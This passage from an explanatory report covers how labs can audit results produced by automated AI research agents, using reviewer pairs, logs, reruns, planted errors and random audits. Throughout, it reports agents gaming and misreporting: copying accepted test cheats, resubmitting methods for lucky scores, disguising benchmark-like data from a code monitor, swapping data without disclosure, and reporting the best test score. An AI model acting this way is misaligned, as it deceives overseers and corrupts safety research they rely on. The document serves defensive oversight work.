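The last row matters most for anyone who relies on model reviewers. The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, a detection rate of over 99%. But agents could still read the rejected code, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat went on to cheat themselves. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread.

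Agents seem to treat the system's acceptance of a cheat as permission to copy it. In another experiment, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Most agents still copied the cheat, which suggests that they also did so because it let them pass a test they couldn't pass honestly. Warnings from honest agents helped much more before the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82% for an accepted one.

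Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater. Every agent could see the code of six neighbours, with no labels. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

These rates won't apply to every system. Every task had a test that a program could pass only by cheating, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem.

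If several automated researchers share findings and code, as the agents in Anthropic's April study did, their reports that a method works are not separate confirmations, because they may all be repeating one agent's error.

### When a second model is worth adding

Suppose a team's first reviewer misses 10% of flaws, and the team rejects any result that either reviewer flags. The formula gives the share of flaws that would still get through with different second reviewers:

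| Second reviewer | Flaws it misses | Correlation with the first | Flaws that both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 10% |
| Equally accurate, very similar errors | 10% | 0.6 | 6.4% |
| Equally accurate, less similar errors | 10% | 0.3 | 3.7% |
| Less accurate, less similar errors | 30% | 0.3 | 7.1% |
| Less accurate, independent errors | 30% | 0 | 3.0% |

A weaker model can be the better addition, but only if its errors are nearly independent of the first reviewer's. Independence is useless on its own, though. A coin toss is independent of the first reviewer, and rejecting every result that comes up heads would cut the share of missed flaws from 10% to 5%, but it would also reject half of the sound results. Even good reviewers add false alarms. If two reviewers each wrongly flag 20% of sound results, and their false alarms are independent, together they flag 36%.

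Giving the second model different evidence may make its review more independent than choosing a model from a different developer. Two models that read the same report will both struggle to find a flaw that the report leaves out. In the tests of model reviewers described earlier, no system questioned the missing disclosures in a psychology paper. In astrophysics, the one reviewer that downloaded cited papers caught far more citation errors than the others. A weaker model that can read an agent's logs might notice undisclosed reruns that two stronger models with only the report would miss.

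The second model should also judge the work before it sees the first model's verdict, and the team should keep that original judgement even if the model later revises it. To test the pair, the team can plant known flaws and count how many both models miss. If one model misses 10% of 200 planted flaws and the other misses 5%, both would miss about one of the same flaws if their errors were independent, and about five if their errors had a correlation of 0.3. Five shared misses would be too few to estimate the correlation precisely but enough to cast serious doubt on independence.

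## Which records and tests let an auditor check a result?

Records of how an agent worked can fill many of the gaps in its report. In one test on AI-generated papers, a model reviewer did about as well as guessing when it had only the paper, but judged 74% of cases correctly when it also had the logs and code. Records show only what the agent did, so an auditor who wants to know whether a result holds beyond the original run has to repeat the work with something changed. Proofs and conceptual arguments need other kinds of checks.

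### Four traps for AI scientists

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two open-source systems that carry out whole research projects, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. A system might succeed on a familiar task by remembering published solutions, so the researchers invented a new task. Each example is a row of symbols, each with one of four shapes and one of four colours. A hidden rule determines which rows to accept, such as those with exactly three triangles and a red symbol in fourth place. The system must develop a method for learning the rule from labelled rows.

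The researchers controlled the data, so they could design a test for each of four pitfalls. To see whether the systems would choose easy benchmarks, they offered 20 datasets of varying difficulty under meaningless names and asked the systems to pick four. They also listed a best previous score for each dataset, which was higher for the easier ones. Agent Laboratory picked the first four on the list in 82% of the runs where it made a choice, although the order was random. The AI Scientist v2 made 47% of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18% when it could not see the scores.

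To test for data leakage, the researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, so even a program that applied the rule perfectly should score only about 80% or 70%. A much higher score would suggest that the system had used the test answers. Neither system had done so, but The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of its 20 runs after replacing the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data of its own. Agent Laboratory made similar substitutions in two runs and disclosed neither in its papers.

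To test for metric misuse, the researchers defined two equally reasonable versions of accuracy and corrupted the test labels so that one came out lower. They found no sign that Agent Laboratory or The AI Scientist v2 favored the higher-scoring version. Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which version the instructions listed first. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither version in 16 of 40 runs and used other measures.

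The clearest fault was selective reporting. The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory both run several experiments and choose which to pursue or report. Luo and colleagues took sets of five finished experiments and reversed the order of their test scores, so that the experiment with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. After the change, The AI Scientist v2 chose that experiment 49% of the time, up from 0%, and Agent Laboratory chose it 10% of the time, up from 1%. A system that chooses by test score tends to report a score that is too high by chance, for the same reason that the best of 150 scores is too high.

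Newer models still have this problem. Both systems ran on models that are now old, but the agents in Epoch AI's 2026 test also repeated training runs until they got a better score.

### What logs and code reveal

Luo and colleagues then tested whether a reviewer could detect the four faults. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had it. Where the systems had not produced enough examples, the researchers planted the fault by editing the code and logs. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged every project from its paper alone, and again with the logs and code. The figures below are from the first version of the study, and later versions give different ones.

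| Fault | Detection rate, paper alone | False alarm rate, paper alone | Detection rate, with logs and code | False alarm rate, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor benchmark choice | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Selective reporting | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 47% | 44% | 78% | 30% |

With only the paper, the reviewer flagged sound projects almost as often as flawed ones. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 results are flawed. At these rates, a reviewer with only the paper would accept 554 results, of which 9.6% would be flawed, barely below the 10% before review. With logs and code, the reviewer would accept 652, of which 3.4% would be flawed, but would also wrongly flag 270 sound results that someone would then have to check.

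The test added the logs and the code together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Luo and colleagues think that logs help most with selective reporting, because they show the runs that the paper omits, and that code helps most with leakage. To expose selective reporting, the log has to be accurate and include every run, even the abandoned ones. The logs in the planted cases accurately recorded the fault, but an agent that can edit its own log could remove the evidence. It is safer for the training system to write the log somewhere the agent can't change it.

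*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) examined 24 automated research systems and found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution logs that an auditor would need to reproduce a run.

### Safeguards in Anthropic's August study

Anthropic's August 2026 study of ten alignment failures used such safeguards, and the cheating the team later found shows where they failed.

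Before training a model, each agent wrote a short paper describing its method, its data and why it expected the method to work. The system froze this text and published it with the result, so the agent could not invent a new explanation to suit the outcome. But the papers made no numerical predictions, so almost any improvement would fit the explanation. Freezing the text also doesn't prevent selection, since the agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure and the winner gets most of the attention. If the team keeps the losing papers, an auditor can at least count the attempts.

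A copy of Claude Opus 4.8 then read the code. It rejected any method that used benchmark data, copied its training data from the agent or another frontier model, or used a larger model to generate data. The evaluator scored only the exact code that had been approved, so an agent could not get harmless code approved and then run something different.

This blocks plain copying, but an agent that knows a benchmark's format can still write similar examples from scratch, which is harder to catch. Chen and colleagues quote one agent that planned to describe such examples as "genuinely generic". The most common form of cheating was resubmitting an approved method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance, which gave the monitor no grounds for rejection. Because the monitor and the agents were the same model, they may also have shared some blind spots.

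Another monitor compared the code with the frozen description. It rejected a method if the code did something materially different, or if the description left out a detail that a reader would need to repeat the work. This check doesn't catch a mistake that appears in both. For example, if the description says to label an answer as sycophantic whenever it contains the word "agree", and the code does exactly that, the two match but many of the labels will be wrong.

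The team stored the held-out questions under a separate user account that the agents had no permission to read. Agents could submit a trained model and receive summary scores on the benchmarks they were optimising, but they never saw the test questions. This protection doesn't rely on the agents obeying a rule against looking.

Isolating a held-out test from the agents doesn't correct a flaw it shares with the original test. For power seeking and privacy violation, the held-out questions came from a different part of a benchmark the agents were already optimising. If that benchmark's scoring rewards an irrelevant habit, the habit will raise the held-out score too. The source benchmarks were also public, so the agents may have seen some of the questions during their own training.

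### Five checks, from cheap to expensive

Suppose an agent reports a training method that halves sycophancy in a small model. The model gave in to a user's mistaken belief on 40% of 500 test questions before training and on 20% after. The agent says the method works because the model learns from pairs of its own answers, one that holds firm and one that gives in. The table shows what an auditor might find. All figures in this example are invented.

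| Check | Cost | Gave in before training | Gave in after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the agent's report) | – | 40% | 20% |
| Same code, same seed | 30 minutes on one GPU | 40% | 20% |
| Same code, five new seeds | 2.5 hours on one GPU | 40% | 27% on average |
| 500 new questions | 3 days of a person's time | 42% | 33% |
| Two other models | A week, mostly spent adapting the code | 38% and 45% | 30% and 45% |
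| Rebuild from the description | 3 weeks for another team | 42% | 40% |

**Rerunning the code** shows that it really produces the reported number, but any bug in it will run again too.

**Changing the seeds** shows how much of the result was luck. A seed is the number that fixes a program's random choices, such as the order of the training examples. The five new runs give 27%, 24%, 29%, 25% and 30%, none of them close to the reported 20%. The agent probably reported an unusually lucky run, and the log should show whether it tried other seeds. The average improvement is 13 points instead of 20, with a margin of error of about three points for the variation between seeds.

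**New data** show whether the effect extends beyond the original test. The improvement shrinks to nine points on the new questions. Perhaps every user in the original test introduced the mistaken belief with "I think the answer is", and the model partly learned to resist that phrase. The auditor would have missed this if the new questions had used the same phrase, as happened with the patterns that agents exploited in Anthropic's April study.

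An auditor can also reanalyse the old data. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) distinguish rebuilding an analysis from testing whether its result survives other reasonable choices on the same data. Here, a different model could judge again which stored answers count as giving in. This requires few resources and would expose a result that depends on one grader's quirks.

**Tests on other models** show how widely the method applies. Of the two tested, one improves by eight points and the other doesn't improve. This rules out a claim about small models in general, but doesn't undermine the result on the original model.

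**An independent rebuild** shows whether the description contains everything needed to reproduce the result. Another team writes its own code without seeing the agent's, and the improvement almost disappears. When the two teams compare programs, they find that the agent's code discards training questions that the model initially answered wrongly, a step missing from the description. With that step added, the rate falls to 33% again. The checks that take less work could not reveal the missing step because they all used the agent's code.

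The checks have narrowed the claim from halving sycophancy to reducing it by about nine points on new questions, in two of three models, provided that the training data leave out questions the model gets wrong. This is still a useful result. The checks can also be done in a different order. For example, if a suitable second test already exists, testing on new data may take less work than running new seeds.

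None of this shows why the method works. The agent credited the pairs of answers, but discarding questions may have mattered more. To find out, the auditor would have to train one model with the pairs without discarding any questions, and another on the same filtered questions without the pairs.

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes a case where the explanation for a result needs its own test. An AI system wrote a paper on detecting jailbreaks by measuring how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ in meaning, but the method failed. The AI-written paper attributes the failure to well-aligned models refusing in consistent, formulaic ways, so that the detector wrongly classifies the prompts as safe. The paper passed correctness checks and a code audit at Agents4Science 2025, a conference for AI-written research. A code audit can support the finding that the detector failed.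 Someone could test the explanation by making the refusals more varied and checking whether detection improves.

### Can AI agents do the replication?

Agents are already good at rerunning code. The benchmark CORE-Bench gives an agent the code and data from a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78% on the hardest version, or 95% after people corrected errors in the grading.

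Rebuilding a method from its description is much harder. PaperBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests whether agents can do this for 20 machine learning papers. The best agent at the time earned 21% of the available marks. On a few of the papers, people with machine learning PhDs earned 41% after 48 hours of work. The agents tested are now several generations old, and current ones would probably do much better.

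Social science benchmarks have also moved towards making agents rebuild the analysis. Several earlier benchmarks gave agents the original code, but Kohler and colleagues provide only the methods and data. This better tests whether the description of the methods is complete, because an agent with the original code can reproduce a result without understanding the method.

An agent's failure to replicate a result is often weak evidence that the result is false. Suppose an agent replicates 70% of sound results and wrongly reports success on 10% of false ones. If 100 of 1,000 results are false, it will report 640 successes, of which only 10 (1.6%) will be for false results. But it will also report 360 failures, of which 270 (75%) will be for sound results. A person should therefore check why a replication failed before rejecting the original result.

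A reported success can also be wrong. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* lists failures that include drifting from the planned method under pressure and declaring success despite obvious problems. Hiding the original score from the replicating agent would help, because an agent that knows the target may keep trying until a run matches it by luck.

### What a proof checker guarantees

Checking a theorem requires no new seeds or data. Ding and colleagues describe formal proof as the purest case of built-in verification. If Lean accepts a proof, the stated theorem follows from the definitions and axioms, barring a bug in the checker. An author can add axioms or leave gaps, but Lean can list everything a proof assumes, so an auditor should ask for that list.

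The checker can't tell whether the stated theorem is the one that people wanted. Suppose a team wants to prove that it can protect a model against backdoors. There are two possible attacks and two defences, and each defence stops only one attack. Consider two formal statements:

- For every attack, there is a defence that stops it.
- There is a defence that stops every attack.

The top statement is true and the bottom one is false. An agent could therefore give a correct proof of the top statement and claim that the model can be protected, even though a developer who doesn't know which attack is coming needs one defence that works against both. A hurried reader could easily confuse the two statements because they use nearly the same words.

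A theorem can also be vacuously true. If its assumptions contradict one another, any conclusion follows from them, and Lean will accept the proof. An auditor can check for this by asking for a proven example that satisfies all the assumptions. The auditor can also test the definitions on known cases. A definition of "backdoor" that leaves out a well-known attack is too narrow, even if the proof is valid.

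Models can help find such problems, but a person still has to decide whether the formal statement captures the intended claim. That claim exists only in ordinary language, so Lean cannot compare the theorem with it. Two people could formalise the claim separately and prove in Lean that their versions are equivalent. This would catch a mistake by one of them, but not a misunderstanding they share. The committee that reviewed OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof was able to find a formal statement that was too weak because its members knew what the theorem was supposed to establish.

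Someone also has to check whether the theorem applies to a real system. If the theorem assumes that an attacker can alter at most 1% of the training data, this means examining how the developer collects that data.

### Arguments with no experiment to rerun

Some alignment research has neither an experiment nor a formal proof. It may propose a definition of deception, or argue that a training method would fail on a much more capable model. An auditor can still break the argument into premises and steps, look for counterexamples, and test any premise about existing models.

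Suppose an agent argues that safety tests provide no evidence about a model with hidden aims, because such a model would recognise the tests and behave well. This depends on how reliably the model recognises tests. If it recognises each test with 90% probability, and misbehaves whenever it fails to recognise one, its chance of passing 50 independent tests is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. In that case, passing all 50 would be strong evidence against hidden aims of this kind.

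But the tests may not be independent. If all 50 share the same giveaway, a model that recognises one will recognise the rest, and the chance of passing them all could be close to 90%. The dispute now depends on how often models recognise tests and whether they recognise the same ones for the same reason. Researchers can study both questions in current models, but whether the answers would apply to a more capable model is a matter of judgement.

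An agent can draft 50 arguments and submit the most persuasive, just as it can run 50 experiments and report the best result. A log of its drafts would show how many it wrote and whether any reached the opposite conclusion. A team could also have another agent make the strongest case it can for the opposite conclusion. If reviewers find both arguments equally convincing, their approval of the original is weak evidence that it is correct.

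The team can measure how well reviewers detect bad arguments by planting flaws in sound ones, such as a hidden contradiction or a word that changes meaning halfway through. The resulting detection rate applies only to flaws that somebody already knows how to construct, and not to a false premise that everyone on the team believes.

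## How should limited human attention be spread over thousands of results?

Checking a single result can take from half an hour to several weeks, so a laboratory whose agents produce thousands of results has to choose which ones people examine. Suppose 200 of 1,000 results are wrong, and a first review catches 60% of the wrong ones but also rejects 10% of the sound ones. The review rejects 120 wrong results and 80 sound ones. Of the 800 it accepts, 80 (10%) are still wrong.

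People won't have time to examine all 800 results, so they should examine every one that could change an important decision and spend much of the remaining time on randomly chosen results and planted errors. Those audits will catch few of the 80 mistakes, but will show roughly how many there are and whether the number is growing.

### Which numbers matter most

Each row of this table changes one number in the example:

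| Change | Results accepted | Wrong results accepted | Share of accepted results that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 80 | 10% |
| 100 results wrong at the start | 850 | 40 | 4.7% |
| 400 results wrong at the start | 700 | 160 | 22.9% |
| Review catches 80% of errors | 760 | 40 | 5.3% |
| Review catches 30% of errors | 860 | 140 | 16.3% |
| Review rejects 20% of sound results | 720 | 80 | 11.1% |

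The pattern follows from a short formula:

wrong accepted / sound accepted = (wrong / sound at the start) × (1 − detection rate) / (1 − false alarm rate)

Halving the initial number of wrong results helps about as much as halving the share that the review misses. The false alarm rate has little effect on what gets through, but it determines how much sound work the laboratory loses. Raising the detection rate by ten percentage points removes a larger share of the missed errors when the reviewer is already good. Going from 80% to 90% halves the missed errors, while going from 30% to 40% removes only a seventh.

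A laboratory has to measure the base rate of errors in its own results, because published figures vary too widely to support a guess. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) ran a checker built on GPT-5 on 2,500 published papers on AI. It flagged at least one potentially serious mistake in 24% of the papers from ICLR, 31% of those from NeurIPS and 36% of those from the journal TMLR. For AI-written work, Liu and colleagues cite a test in which four of seven manuscripts contained incorrect or invented numbers.

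### Random audits

Auditors can estimate how many accepted results are wrong by closely examining a random sample. Suppose they examine 300 and find no errors. If a share p of the accepted results were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 sound ones would be (1 − p)^300. That chance drops below 5% once p reaches 1%, so the auditors can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is no higher than about 1%. For any sample of n results with no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is roughly 3/n.

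This assumes that the auditors never miss an error. If they catch only 60% of errors, the bound rises from 1% to 1% / 0.6, or about 1.7%. The sample also has to be random. Agents must not be able to predict it, and auditors must not skip the tedious cases.

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose that independent auditors question the people responsible for a piece of AI-assisted research, in meetings of perhaps 90 minutes, to find out whether they understand it. Auditors may drop an audit that they chose themselves because the work looked risky, but they must carry out the ones drawn at random.

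Bodkin and colleagues also calculate how many random audits it takes to find at least one failure. The last row of the table extends their calculation to rarer failures.

| Share of work that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding a failure | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |

A sample of 300 with no errors bounds the error rate at about 1% whether the agents produced 5,000 results or 500,000. But 1% of 500,000 is 5,000 wrong results, so a laboratory that cares about the total number of errors has to audit more as its output grows.

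The same problem arises within a single report. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, consider a reviewer who checks five randomly chosen claims per report, when half of all reports are sound and the rest contain two false claims each. Passing the check raises the chance that a report is sound from 50% to 82% if it makes 10 claims, but only to 53% if it makes 80. An agent can therefore weaken a fixed check by padding its report with true but trivial claims. To keep the chance above 80%, the reviewer would have to check 5 claims out of 10, but 40 out of 80.

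### Planted errors

The 1.7% bound assumes that auditors catch 60% of errors. The laboratory can check this by hiding 50 known flaws among the results. If the auditors find 30, their estimated detection rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 46% to 72%.

The laboratory can then estimate how many natural errors a review missed. In the opening example, the review caught 120 errors. If that was 60% of the total, there were 200 errors and the review missed 80. But the detection rate could be between 46% and 72%, so the review could have missed from about 46 to 140.

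All of this assumes that natural errors are as easy to find as planted ones, which is hard to check. Litvak's first set of planted errors was too easy for the models to be a useful test, and it took several revisions to fix. A laboratory that had stopped at the first set would have overestimated its reviewers. The measured detection rate also depends on the mix of errors. Bianchi and colleagues planted 90 errors, and their checker found 67% of those in mathematics but only 54% of those in cross-references.

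Reviewers should also not know how many errors to expect. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) tested models with and without telling them the correct number of errors. With that hint, GPT-5.4's score for reporting the right number rose from 0.58 to 0.99, while its score for describing the right errors stayed at 0.20. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the hint also raised the second score, from 0.28 to 0.51, so a test that included the hint would overstate the model's usual performance. Planting only a few errors in each report also helps. Zubeldia and colleagues limited themselves to four per copy of a paper, to stay closer to what a reviewer normally sees.

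Errors that have survived one review are also harder to find than errors in general. Suppose 100 of the 200 wrong results have obvious flaws, which reviewers catch 90% of the time, and the other 100 have subtle flaws, which they catch 30% of the time. The first review catches 120, or 60%. Of the 80 left, 10 have obvious flaws and 70 have subtle ones, so auditors with the same skills would catch only 30, or 38%. A clean sample of 300 would then bound the error rate at 2.7%, not the 1.7% implied by a 60% catch rate. The laboratory should therefore test its auditors on planted errors that the first reviewer has already missed.

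### Comparing what two reviewers find

Two people who review the same work separately can estimate how many errors they both missed, without anyone deliberately planting errors in it. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations. According to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), software engineers have used it since the work of Eick and colleagues to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection.

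Say the first reviewer finds 20 errors and the second finds 15, with 10 in common. The first reviewer found 10 of the second's 15 errors, which suggests a detection rate of two thirds. If 20 errors are two thirds of the total, the total is 30:

estimated total = (found by first × found by second) / found by both = (20 × 15) / 10 = 30

Together the reviewers found 25 different errors, so about five remain.

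The formula assumes that the reviewers find errors independently. If they share blind spots, the estimate is too low. Suppose there are really 40 errors, and 10 of them are of a kind that neither reviewer can see. The reviewers would still produce the same two lists, and the estimate would still be 30. Pairing two model reviewers is risky because models often miss the same flaws.

Other faults push the estimate up. If five of the first reviewer's 20 errors are false alarms that the second reviewer didn't raise, the correct estimate is 15 × 15 / 10, or about 23. Somebody should confirm each reported error before counting it. Dividing the work also inflates the estimate, because a reviewer who reads only the code and another who reads only the text will rarely find the same error, even if together they find every error.

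The laboratory has to record which errors each reviewer found, as well as how many. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) offers methods for cases where nobody recorded which errors were found by more than one reviewer, but says that estimates using this overlap should be more precise.

### Auditing by stakes

A random audit is as likely to check a minor result about training speed as one that could affect whether a model is released. Suppose that 40 of the 800 accepted results could change a deployment decision, and that a mistake in one of them does 100 times as much harm as a mistake elsewhere. If 10% of the results in each group are wrong, there are 4 mistakes among the 40 and 76 among the rest. Counting a mistake elsewhere as one unit of harm, the total expected harm is 476 units.

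The laboratory can do 100 audits, and its auditors catch 60% of errors. If it chooses all 100 results at random, it prevents about 36 units of harm on average. If it audits all 40 of the important results and 60 of the others, it prevents about 244 units, nearly seven times as much.

That gain depends on somebody recognising the important results in advance, and a model may not be the best judge. In Bianchi and colleagues' study, people classed 86 of the mistakes they confirmed as potentially serious. The checker classed 76 of the confirmed mistakes that way, but these included only 62 of the 86, so relying on it would have missed 24. A result can also become important later, when somebody builds on it, so the laboratory should audit a result before first relying on it for a major decision.

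If auditors check a larger share of the important results than of the others, an estimate of the overall error rate has to weight each group by its size. Suppose they find 6 errors among the 40 important results and 3 in a sample of 60 from the other 760. The sample implies about 38 errors among the 760, so the estimate for the whole pile is 44 errors in 800 results, or 5.5%. The unweighted rate, 9 errors in 100 audits, would overstate this at 9%.

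### Letting a model choose what people read

Using a model reviewer's scores is an easier way to decide what people read. In *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)*, Pal and Mueller (2026) built a dashboard for choosing among papers by FARS, an automated researcher that wrote more than 166 papers in about 417 hours. They plotted the first 103 papers by a model reviewer's score and keyword rarity, and suggest that experts start with those high on both.

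These scores would not separate the papers well. About three quarters of them fell between 5 and 6, so small differences would decide which papers people read. The rarity measure compares each paper only with the other 102, and an old idea with unusual keywords would score well. Pal and Mueller found that low-scoring papers drew more complaints about weak comparisons and poor statistics, but the scores and the complaints came from the same AI reviews. They say that errors in the papers and the reviews may compound. No experts have yet evaluated the dashboard.

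Even very good scores can do only so much when people read few results. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, give a formula for the errors that remain if people read the lowest-scoring results and catch every error in them:

error rate among unread results = original error rate × (1 − share of errors read) / (1 − share of results read)

In the running example, people might read the 40 lowest-scoring of the 800 accepted results. If the scores are useless, the error rate among the other 760 stays at 10%. If those 40 contain a quarter of all the errors, it falls to 7.9%. With perfect scores, all 40 would be wrong, and the rate would still be 5.3%.

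Gulati and Wunder tested three small models on maths questions. A classifier that read the judging model's internal activations put between 1.3 and 22.5 percentage points more of the errors in the lowest-scoring 5% of answers than the model's own yes-or-no probability did. But the classifier ranked answers less well when they moved it to a different dataset and changed some other settings. Gulati and Wunder also assume that nobody is trying to manipulate the scores.

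### A staged process

Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026), in *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, propose a more elaborate form of triage for conferences. Per 1,000 submissions, it works like this:

| Stage | Reader | Papers in | Papers out | Expert hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check of form and basic soundness | AI | 1,000 | 800 | 0 |
| Ranking of short summaries | Authors of other submissions | 800 | 300 | 1,600 |
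| Three full reviews per paper | Authors of other submissions | 300 | 245 | 1,800 |

In the second stage, an author ranks ten summaries in about an hour, and 20 different authors rank each paper. The total is 3.4 hours per paper, compared with 6 hours for three full reviews of two hours each.

In simulations based on the NeurIPS experiments, the staged process accepts 81% of the papers that belong in the top quarter, while the current process accepts 63%. Arbuzov and colleagues later reran the simulation with the noisier ratings of ICLR 2027. The staged process found 76% of the best quarter, compared with 57% for three full reviews. At three hours per full review, the staged process would take about 87 working years, less than half their estimate for the conference's first round.

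The design's biggest assumption is that an author can judge a paper from a summary as well as a reviewer can from the full text. If the rankings are three times as noisy as assumed, the design still finds 71% of the best quarter. A shorter version, at 2 hours per submission, matches today's 63% if the rankings are as accurate as assumed, but finds only 52% if they are three times as noisy.

An alignment laboratory could not simply copy this process. Each conference submission comes with an author who can review other submissions, but an agent's report adds no reviewer. At 3.4 hours each, 1,000 results would take 85 people a full working week. "Quality" again means only what readers agree on, and a leak between training and test data would not show up in a summary. The laboratory can still use the same order of stages, with quick checks on every result and slower ones on a few.

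### Why some random audits have to stay

Arbuzov and colleagues propose sending a random 5% of the papers that the AI rejects to the next stage, to estimate how many good papers it wrongly rejects. A laboratory worried about safety faces more danger from flawed results that its AI reviewer accepts, so it also needs to audit a random sample of the accepted results.

Suppose people read only the 200 results that the first review rejected. They find that 120 are wrong, but the review also accepted 80 wrong results. A month later, the agents' errors have become harder to spot, and the review catches only 60 of 200 wrong results. It now accepts 140 wrong results instead of 80, but the people reading rejected results see half as many errors as before and may conclude that the agents have improved. Auditors who checked 100 random accepted results and caught 60% of the errors would find about 10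 instead of 6. That difference is small in one batch but would be hard to miss over several.

Errors can become harder to spot because agents learn what the reviewer likes. Liu and colleagues cite a test in which AI reviewers accepted fabricated papers up to 82% of the time. Automated audits need checking too. In *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026), people rechecked 20 of a model's audit labels and kept 14. Those 20 were not a random sample, so the 70% they kept is not an estimate of the model's overall accuracy.

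Random audits may also improve the work itself. Barnett, Zardo and Graves (2018), in *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research*, simulated a world in which laboratories that publish more pass on their habits more. Without audits, 99.8% of the simulations ended with the highest possible rate of false positives. They suggest auditing laboratories at random and removing those that produce too many false positives. Auditing and removing AI agents in the same way would also favour agents whose errors the auditors can't see.

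### A weekly plan for an invented laboratory

An invented laboratory's agents produce 1,000 results a week, and a model reviewer with access to the logs and code passes 800 of them. Five auditors have 32 hours each, or 160 in total, which they divide as follows:

| Work | Results per week | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Results that could change a deployment decision, each audited separately by two people for three hours | 10 | 60 |
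| Random audits of passed results, one hour each | 50 | 50 |
| Planted errors, including five hours to prepare them | 10 | 15 |
| Passed results with the lowest scores, one hour each | 10 | 10 |
| Random audits of rejected results, one hour each | 10 | 10 |
| Confirming errors, settling disputes and third reviews | – | 15 |

One auditor prepares the planted errors by putting flaws into copies of 25 sound results, with a model's help, and submitting them to the model reviewer. The reviewer accepts about 10, which the auditor mixes into the other auditors' queue. The laboratory keeps all 25 flawed copies away from its agents, because the agents in Vaid's experiments copied even rejected cheats from a shared record.

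Suppose that after five weeks the auditors have seen 50 planted errors and found 30 of them, or 60%. After six weeks, they have done 300 random audits. If 10% of passed results are wrong, they will have found about 18 errors in those audits. Correcting for the errors they miss gives an estimated error rate of 10%, with a plausible range of 6% to 15%. If they found no errors, they could bound the rate at about 1.7%. The weeks can be combined only if the agents and the model reviewer have stayed the same, so the count has to restart when a new model is introduced.

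The laboratory sets its stopping rules before the first audit:

- If either auditor finds a serious error in an important result, any decision that relies on it waits. If only one of them found it, a third person reviews the result.
- If auditors confirm seven or more errors in a week's 50 random audits, the laboratory accepts no more results until it has found the cause.
- If auditors find fewer than 25 of the last 50 planted errors, the laboratory stops quoting an error rate until their detection improves.
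- If an auditor can't check a result because logs or seeds are missing, it counts as a failure.

The threshold of seven errors is a compromise, because a lower one would detect a rise in the error rate sooner but cause more needless stops. Auditors would normally find about three errors in 50 audits, and chance alone would produce seven or more in about 3% of weeks. If the true error rate doubled, the rule would stop the laboratory within four weeks 86% of the time.

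The last rule could be burdensome at first, since Ding and colleagues found that most automated research systems don't release such records. Without it, though, an agent with poor records would look better than one with good records. Bodkin and colleagues similarly put work on hold when an audit can't take place, and would suspend a unit's right to release anything after repeated failures.

The laboratory will sometimes want to replace its model reviewer. In *Who Should Verify?*, Bui and Mai (2026) work out the fewest verified answers needed to choose between review procedures. In the simplest case, two reviewers judge the same results, and people need to check only the results on which the reviewers disagree. Suppose there are 40 of these, and after 30 checks reviewer A has been right 21 times and reviewer B 9 times. B can't make up a gap of 12 in the remaining 10 checks, so checking can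 stop.

This plan catches only about five of the week's 80 errors. If people instead spent an hour on each of the 800 passed results, they would need five times as many hours and would still miss 32 errors. Raising the model reviewer's detection rate from 60% to 80% would remove 40 errors a week. The auditors' findings are therefore most useful for fixing the reviewer and the agents. After using an error to improve the reviewer, the laboratory needs new planted errors to test it.

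### Errors that the plan would miss

Suppose one accepted result in 10,000 contains a mistake that could lead to a disaster. The laboratory accepts about 41,600 results a year, so about four such mistakes would get through each year. To show that the rate is no higher than this, even perfect auditors would need to check 30,000 randomly chosen results without finding such a mistake. At 50 audits a week, that would take more than 11 years. Choosing which results to audit by their stakes helps only if somebody recognises that the results containing these mistakes are important.

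Audits can miss errors that agents have selected to look right, even when those errors are common. An agent might produce them without intending to deceive, by writing several versions of a report and submitting the one that a model reviewer rates highest. If auditors catch 60% of planted errors but only 5% of errors selected to look right, then finding no errors in 300 audits is consistent with such errors in as many as 20% of accepted results. If many results share one piece of faulty code, auditors may overlook the same flaw every time.

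*From Output Quality to Auditability* (Qian and Ge, 2026) lists detecting work shaped to appear trustworthy as a problem for future research. In the meantime, a laboratory could have an agent plant errors meant to fool the laboratory's auditors, and count how many they find. The resulting detection rate would apply only to that agent, because a more capable one might hide its errors better.

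## Can results that each passed review still add up to a wrong safety assessment?

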